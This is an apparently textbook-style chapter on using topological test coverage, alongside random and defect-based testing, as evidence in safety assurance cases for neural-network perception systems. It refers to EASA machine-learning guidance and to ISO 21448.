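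## Using topological coverage as evidence in an assurance case

Coverage can show an assessor where tests are missing, but this is only one part of an argument that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Claims–Arguments–Evidence, a common way to write such an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes a fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Assessors also look for defeaters, which are findings that would make a step in the argument fail.

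### Six premises and their defeaters

Suppose a developer claims that a network meets a requirement for every input in the requirement region. To argue for this claim using topological coverage, the developer needs six premises.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain:** the stated domain contains every relevant condition of use | Expert review of parameters and ranges, hazard analysis, records of actual use | A relevant condition that no parameter represents, or use outside the stated ranges |
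| **Distance:** tests that are close together differ little in ways that matter | Experiments that change one parameter at a time | Inputs at almost the same position with very different results |
| **Coverage:** every input in the requirement region is within the covering radius of a test | Homology with the boundary included, and the uncovered share of the region | An open gap, an unjustified exclusion or a wrongly recorded test |
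| **Expected outputs:** the answers used to mark the tests are right | Independent checks of the labels and of the requirement | A wrong label, or an unsafe output that meets the written requirement |
| **Results:** the network passes the tests | A complete log from the version due for release | A failed test, or a later change to the network |
| **Behaviour between tests:** success at a test carries over to nearby inputs | Certified regions, or margins with a valid Lipschitz constant | A failure within the covering radius of a passed test |

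All six premises have to hold, so doubts about them accumulate. If an assessor is 95% confident in each one, the probability that all six are true may be as low as 70%, because six separate 5% chances of error can add up to 30%. (The worked figures in this section follow from the formulas and earlier examples, not from published experiments, except where a source is named.)

The domain premise is hard to establish for a system that operates in the open world. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that nobody can fully specify such an environment, and that it can change after the design is finished. A condition that nobody identified has no axis in the space, so tests can cover the whole space without including that condition.

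Errors in the expected outputs are also easy to miss. Suppose the annotators leave cyclists unlabelled in both the training and the test images. A network that has learned to ignore cyclists then passes every test. A second team can find the mistake by labelling a sample of the images independently, unless its instructions also omit cyclists. The requirement may also be wrong. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for a difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires.

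Test results apply only to the model version that was tested. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The developer of such an application cannot assume that the tested version is still in use.

A single failed test disproves the claim that the network meets the requirement everywhere. The developer can fix the network, exclude the condition from the ODD, or argue that another part of the system, such as a runtime monitor, prevents the failure from causing harm. Each choice changes the argument and needs new evidence.

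### The case for coverage as evidence

NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, makes a strong case for measuring input coverage. Structural coverage does not apply to many AI components, so coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether their tests are adequate. Developers often report how many miles a vehicle has driven instead, but even a high mileage may not include rare combinations of conditions. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash involving four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car.

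If those factors were the axes of the test space, having no tests near that combination would leave a gap. With four axes and the boundary included, the gap would add 1 to β₃. NIST's tools count combinations of values and do not calculate homology, so its argument supports topological coverage only as one kind of input-space coverage.

Topology has an advantage over counting bins because its results do not depend on where the bin edges are. Suppose a tester divides an axis into bins 0.25 wide. Tests at 0 and 0.49 fill the first two bins, although the gap between them is almost twice as wide as a bin. So do tests at 0.24 and 0.26, which are almost identical. Balls with a fixed radius around each test distinguish these cases.

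A developer can also calculate coverage before training a network and add new data to fill the gaps. NIST lists work in which Gladisch and colleagues (2020) used combinatorial coverage in a similar way, to decide which images to add to a computer-vision dataset.

### Objections to treating coverage as sufficient

A useless network can get the same coverage score as an excellent one, so the argument has separate premises for the test results and for behaviour between tests. The score can still depend on the network, because the evidence for the distance metric and the radius may come from it. In part of the domain of the two-unit camera network from the earlier example, a change in illumination affects the output twice as much as an equal change in distance, so a tester might give illumination twice the weight in the metric. If retraining changed that ratio, the old coverage score would rest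 on a metric that no longer reflected the network's behaviour.

Reaching a faulty region does not guarantee that a test will reveal the fault. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) cites a model of conventional software in which a test must execute the faulty code, disturb the program's state and change the output. Coverage meets only the first condition. But a test has to reach a region before it can reveal a fault there, so a gap in coverage is strong evidence against a claim of adequate testing. The absence of gaps is much weaker evidence that the network is safe, and the limited evidence on whether coverage predicts faults is no reason to give it more weight.

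Coverage by balls is also very sensitive to the chosen radius, as Hirschle and colleagues found (reviewed by Stefani and colleagues). Fixing the radius in advance limits this problem but does not show that the radius is reasonable.

The number of tests grows rapidly with each added dimension, which is harder to deal with. Testers can apply the metric to a few parameters that the hazard analysis identifies as important, but the result supports a claim about only those parameters.

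If certified regions replace the balls and cover the whole domain, coverage becomes part of a proof, and the argument no longer needs the distance premise. It still needs the domain to be right and the requirement to describe safe behaviour.

### How often conditions occur

Topological coverage treats every part of the domain as equally important, however often the system operates there. The earlier failure disc, with a radius of 0.05, occupies 0.8% of the camera system's domain. The system's failure rate equals the share of actual use that falls inside the disc. That share could be 20% or one in a million, and the coverage score would be the same.

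To estimate how often a system will fail, testers need independent cases drawn at random from actual use. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that n such cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.0001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 cases without a failure are therefore enough. If the plan allows for one failure, it needs about 47,400. Tests added to fill coverage gaps do not count toward either total, because their positions do not reflect how often the conditions occur.

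The aviation regulator EASA asks developers for a related kind of evidence. Its objective LM-04 calls for a generalisation bound, which limits the difference between a network's error rate during development and its error rate in operation. One such bound depends on the size n of the training set, the permitted chance δ that the bound is wrong, and the VC dimension d, a measure of how many patterns a type of model can fit:

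gap < √((d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n).

With d = 10,000, a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 23 percentage points. This is far too loose for safety work, and large networks can have much higher VC dimensions. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and mentions bounds based on a large test set as an alternative.

A network can pass 30,000 random tests and still fail in a rare, severe condition. Suppose the condition occurs once in 100,000 uses and the network always fails in it. A random sample of 30,000 cases has only about a 26% chance of including the condition. If the network never fails elsewhere, the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses is still true. Yet a fleet with a million uses a day would have about ten of these failures daily, and each might be fatal.

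A tester who plans by coverage can create tests for this condition without waiting for it to occur. If 299 independent cases drawn at random from the condition all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability there is below about 1%. Because the condition accounts for one use in 100,000, it would then add less than one in ten million to the overall failure probability. This calculation requires a sound estimate of how often the condition occurs.

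Random sampling can include conditions that nobody thought to name. An assurance case therefore needs both random tests to estimate how often the system fails and coverage to find untested conditions in the stated domain.

### What EASA and ISO require

EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning (Concept Paper Issue 02) distinguishes completeness, whether the data cover the ODD, from representativeness, whether they have the right distribution. The following objectives are the most relevant to coverage.

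| Objective | What EASA asks for | Possible use of topological coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DA-07 | Validated requirements, with an expert review of the ODD's parameters, ranges and interdependencies | None, because the metric takes the ODD as given |
| DM-07 | Verified data, including checks of completeness and representativeness | Locating gaps, but not checking the distribution |
| DM-08 | A test set that covers the whole ODD | Measuring coverage at a stated radius |
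| LM-10 | Tests of the trained model against all its requirements | Measuring coverage within each requirement region |
| LM-12 | Evidence that the model is stable throughout the ODD, including edge and corner cases | Choosing where to test stability |
| LM-16 | "Verification of verification" | Showing where the tests leave gaps |

EASA groups DM-08 and LM-16 under "verification of verification", which concerns whether the checks themselves were adequate. For DM-08, EASA's anticipated means of compliance is "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Stefani and colleagues point out that the guidance does not specify how to demonstrate that the test set has reached the necessary level, so an applicant cannot cite a percentage as sufficient.

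None of the methods that EASA lists for assessing completeness is topological. One method divides the input space into boxes and counts the data points in each. The closest to topology is principal component analysis, which projects the data onto two or three axes so that an expert can look for clusters and empty spaces. However, a projection can hide a gap. For example, points on the surface of a ball fill a whole disc when projected onto a plane, but homology computed on the original three-dimensional points would detect the empty space inside.

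EASA does not present its list as exhaustive, so an applicant could propose a topological method. A score from that method alone would probably not be enough, because EASA expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and expert judgement.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A test set spread evenly across the ODD contains too many rare conditions to reflect actual use, while a random sample from actual use may contain none. One solution is to draw a random sample, add tests to fill its gaps, and label the two groups so that only the random sample is used to calculate the failure rate.

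EASA is still revising its approach. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) and the June 2026 Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. EASA also suggests in the paper that regulators ask whether validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but does not prescribe a coverage metric.

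According to EASA (2026), Issue 03 adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and was open for comment until 12 August. A second rulemaking proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Applicants therefore need to check the wording and numbering of these objectives against the version that applies to their project.

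ISO 21448:2022 addresses the safety of the intended function in road vehicles. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) explains that the standard requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report, mentions equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing but does not define them mathematically, according to *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021). Neither paper says that the ISO documents name or accept topological coverage. A developer can offer the metric as supporting evidence but should not assume that an assessor will recognise it as an established method.

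### When a new failure changes the coverage claim

An equivalence class is a group of inputs that testers expect to produce the same kind of result, so one test can represent the whole group. Cheng and Yan argue that for a neural network, this expectation is only a belief based on expert judgement and the tests so far. They therefore call it "believed equivalence" and explain how to revise the classes when a new test result contradicts them.

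Suppose experts believe a network will detect the vehicle ahead on any straight road in sunny weather, but it misses a white vehicle on a straight road covered with snow. If the network is at fault, the developers should modify it so that the results agree again across the class of sunny, straight-road scenes. If they judge that the network is implemented correctly and the class is too broad, they should divide the class by splitting an existing category, such as separating white vehicles from others, or by adding a new one, such as snow on the road.

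Dividing the class makes the test records consistent, but the network still misses the vehicle. The developers have to treat the snowy class as failed in the assurance case until they fix the network, exclude snowy conditions or provide another safeguard.

The change can also invalidate an earlier claim of 100% coverage. Suppose a test set covers every pair of values from 50 categories with two values each. Adding a category for snow creates 100 new pairs that include snow. The failed test covers 50 of them, one for each original category. A second test in snow, with every other value reversed, would cover the remaining 50 if that combination were possible. Coverage would then return to 100%, but two tests would be very little evidence of how the network behaves in snow.

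More generally, suppose the tests cover every combination of values for any γ of m categories, and no category has more than S values. Cheng and Yan prove that a division then requires at most C(m, γ − 1) × S^γ extra tests, where C(m, γ − 1) is the number of ways to choose γ − 1 of the m categories. For the snow example, with γ = 2, the bound is 200, which is far from tight.

Full coverage of all combinations is much harder to maintain. Cheng and Yan tested a lane-keeping network with six inputs and sorted its steering outputs into five classes, from strong left to strong right. Their software divided the range of an input whenever two tests in the same group of inputs produced different classes.

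| Tests examined | Intervals for the six inputs | Possible combinations | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 | 2.0% |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 | 0.7% |

The intervals come from the experiment, and the last two columns follow from them by multiplication and division. The testers examined 80 times as many cases, but the highest coverage they could have reached fell by about two thirds because the classes became much finer. Cheng and Yan observe that the number of divisions grew slowly after 40,000 tests, but the number of combinations still rose by another 22% between 60,000 and 80,000 tests. Changing the order in which the software considered the inputs also changed the intervals. The divisions marked differences in steering, not failures, so an assessor should not count them as faults.

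A new failure can show that the covering radius was too large. Suppose the 25 tests of the full grid pass and cover the domain at a radius of 0.2. A user then reports a failure, and the tester runs further tests and traces it to the disc around (0.875, 0.625). The edge of the disc is about 0.127 from the nearest passed tests, so the evidence no longer supports a radius of 0.2. If the tester reduces the radius to 0.125, coverage by the original tests falls from 100% to 78.5%, and 16 holes open.

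The tester could use the smaller radius only near the failure, but would need a reason to believe that the rest of the domain is different. If the developers retrain the network, they should not simply restore the old radius, because the failure showed that the original justification for it was wrong. EASA also warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new, independent one.

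The evidence that needs updating depends on what changed. Under EASA's guidance on reusing a model, moving to another airport may change the ODD, so the applicant must verify the data again, including their completeness. A new training environment does not normally require repeating the data verification, but the applicant must test the model again. DM-08 and LM-16 apply after every kind of change that EASA lists.

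### Defect-based testing

Topological coverage finds gaps along the axes a tester has chosen, while defect-based testing can reveal that an axis is missing. Defect-based testing starts with a list of ways the system might fail and looks for inputs that could trigger each one. Sahu and Carlan adapt this approach to neural networks in four steps.

1. The tester chooses a data metric or method and identifies the kind of defect it can reveal.
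2. The tester measures the existing data and, if the result is below the target, collects or generates more.
3. A fitness function, such as the share of stop signs that the network misses, shows whether the new data are harder for the network.
4. The tester can repeat the process with other metrics to look for different kinds of defects.

Sahu and Carlan applied the process to a network that identifies railway tracks in images. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%, but the weather labels did not include fog. When they added artificial fog to the images, the network's score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The score measures how closely the areas the network marks match the correct ones. In a similar experiment with traffic signs, artificial snow increased the share of missed stop signs from 3.33% to 32.6%.

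Adding an axis to the camera system's test space can reduce topological coverage. Suppose the tester adds fog, scaled from 0 to 1 like distance and illumination. The square becomes a cube, and the original 25 tests, all run in clear air, lie on one face. At a radius of 0.2, they cover less than 20% of the cube. The earlier figure of 100% was correct for the square, but it did not support a claim about a system that also has to work in fog.

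The results with fog and snow are also limited because artificial fog may differ from real fog, and dense enough fog would obscure any camera's view. The tester therefore has to check that the conditions are within the ODD and look realistic. Tests chosen for their difficulty cannot be used to estimate how often the system fails in normal use.

Sahu and Carlan suggest using the fitness function to filter the new data so that the test set keeps the harder cases. A coverage claim also needs the easier cases. If the network passes a new test that fills a gap, the result is evidence about that region, and deleting the test would reopen the gap. Testers can keep the harder cases in a separate set for finding defects and use every valid test to calculate coverage.

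The process can address only the kinds of defects someone has identified. Sahu and Carlan therefore recommend a runtime monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs after deployment. In their traffic-sign experiment, the network missed 7.9% of the stop signs in the snowy images that the monitor let through. Failures on inputs that pass the monitor show the remaining risk, and developers can use them to add new conditions to the domain and new tests to the next version.

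### Reporting checklist

A coverage report should give an assessor enough information to repeat the calculation and challenge its assumptions. The example in the table is the camera system with the centre test missing.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space | The parameters, their ranges and any known conditions left out | Distance and illumination, each scaled from 0 to 1; fog and dirt on the lens left out |
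| Distance | The formula, the scaling of each axis and the evidence for both | Straight-line distance with equal weights; no supporting evidence yet |
| Scale | The covering radius, the reason for it and the smallest radius that covers the domain | 0.2, assumed for illustration; 0.25 would cover the square |
| Boundary | How the calculation treats the edges, and any strip without a guarantee | All four sides included; no strip left out |
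| Gaps | The location and size of each gap, and the uncovered share of each requirement region | One gap around (0.5, 0.5), 1.1% of the square; none in the region for requirement B |
| Exclusions | Each excluded combination, whether it is impossible, harmless or rare, and who accepted the reason | None |
| Retesting after change | The versions tested, and the changes that require new tests or a new calculation | Rerun all 24 tests after retraining; recalculate coverage if the ODD, distance or radius changes |
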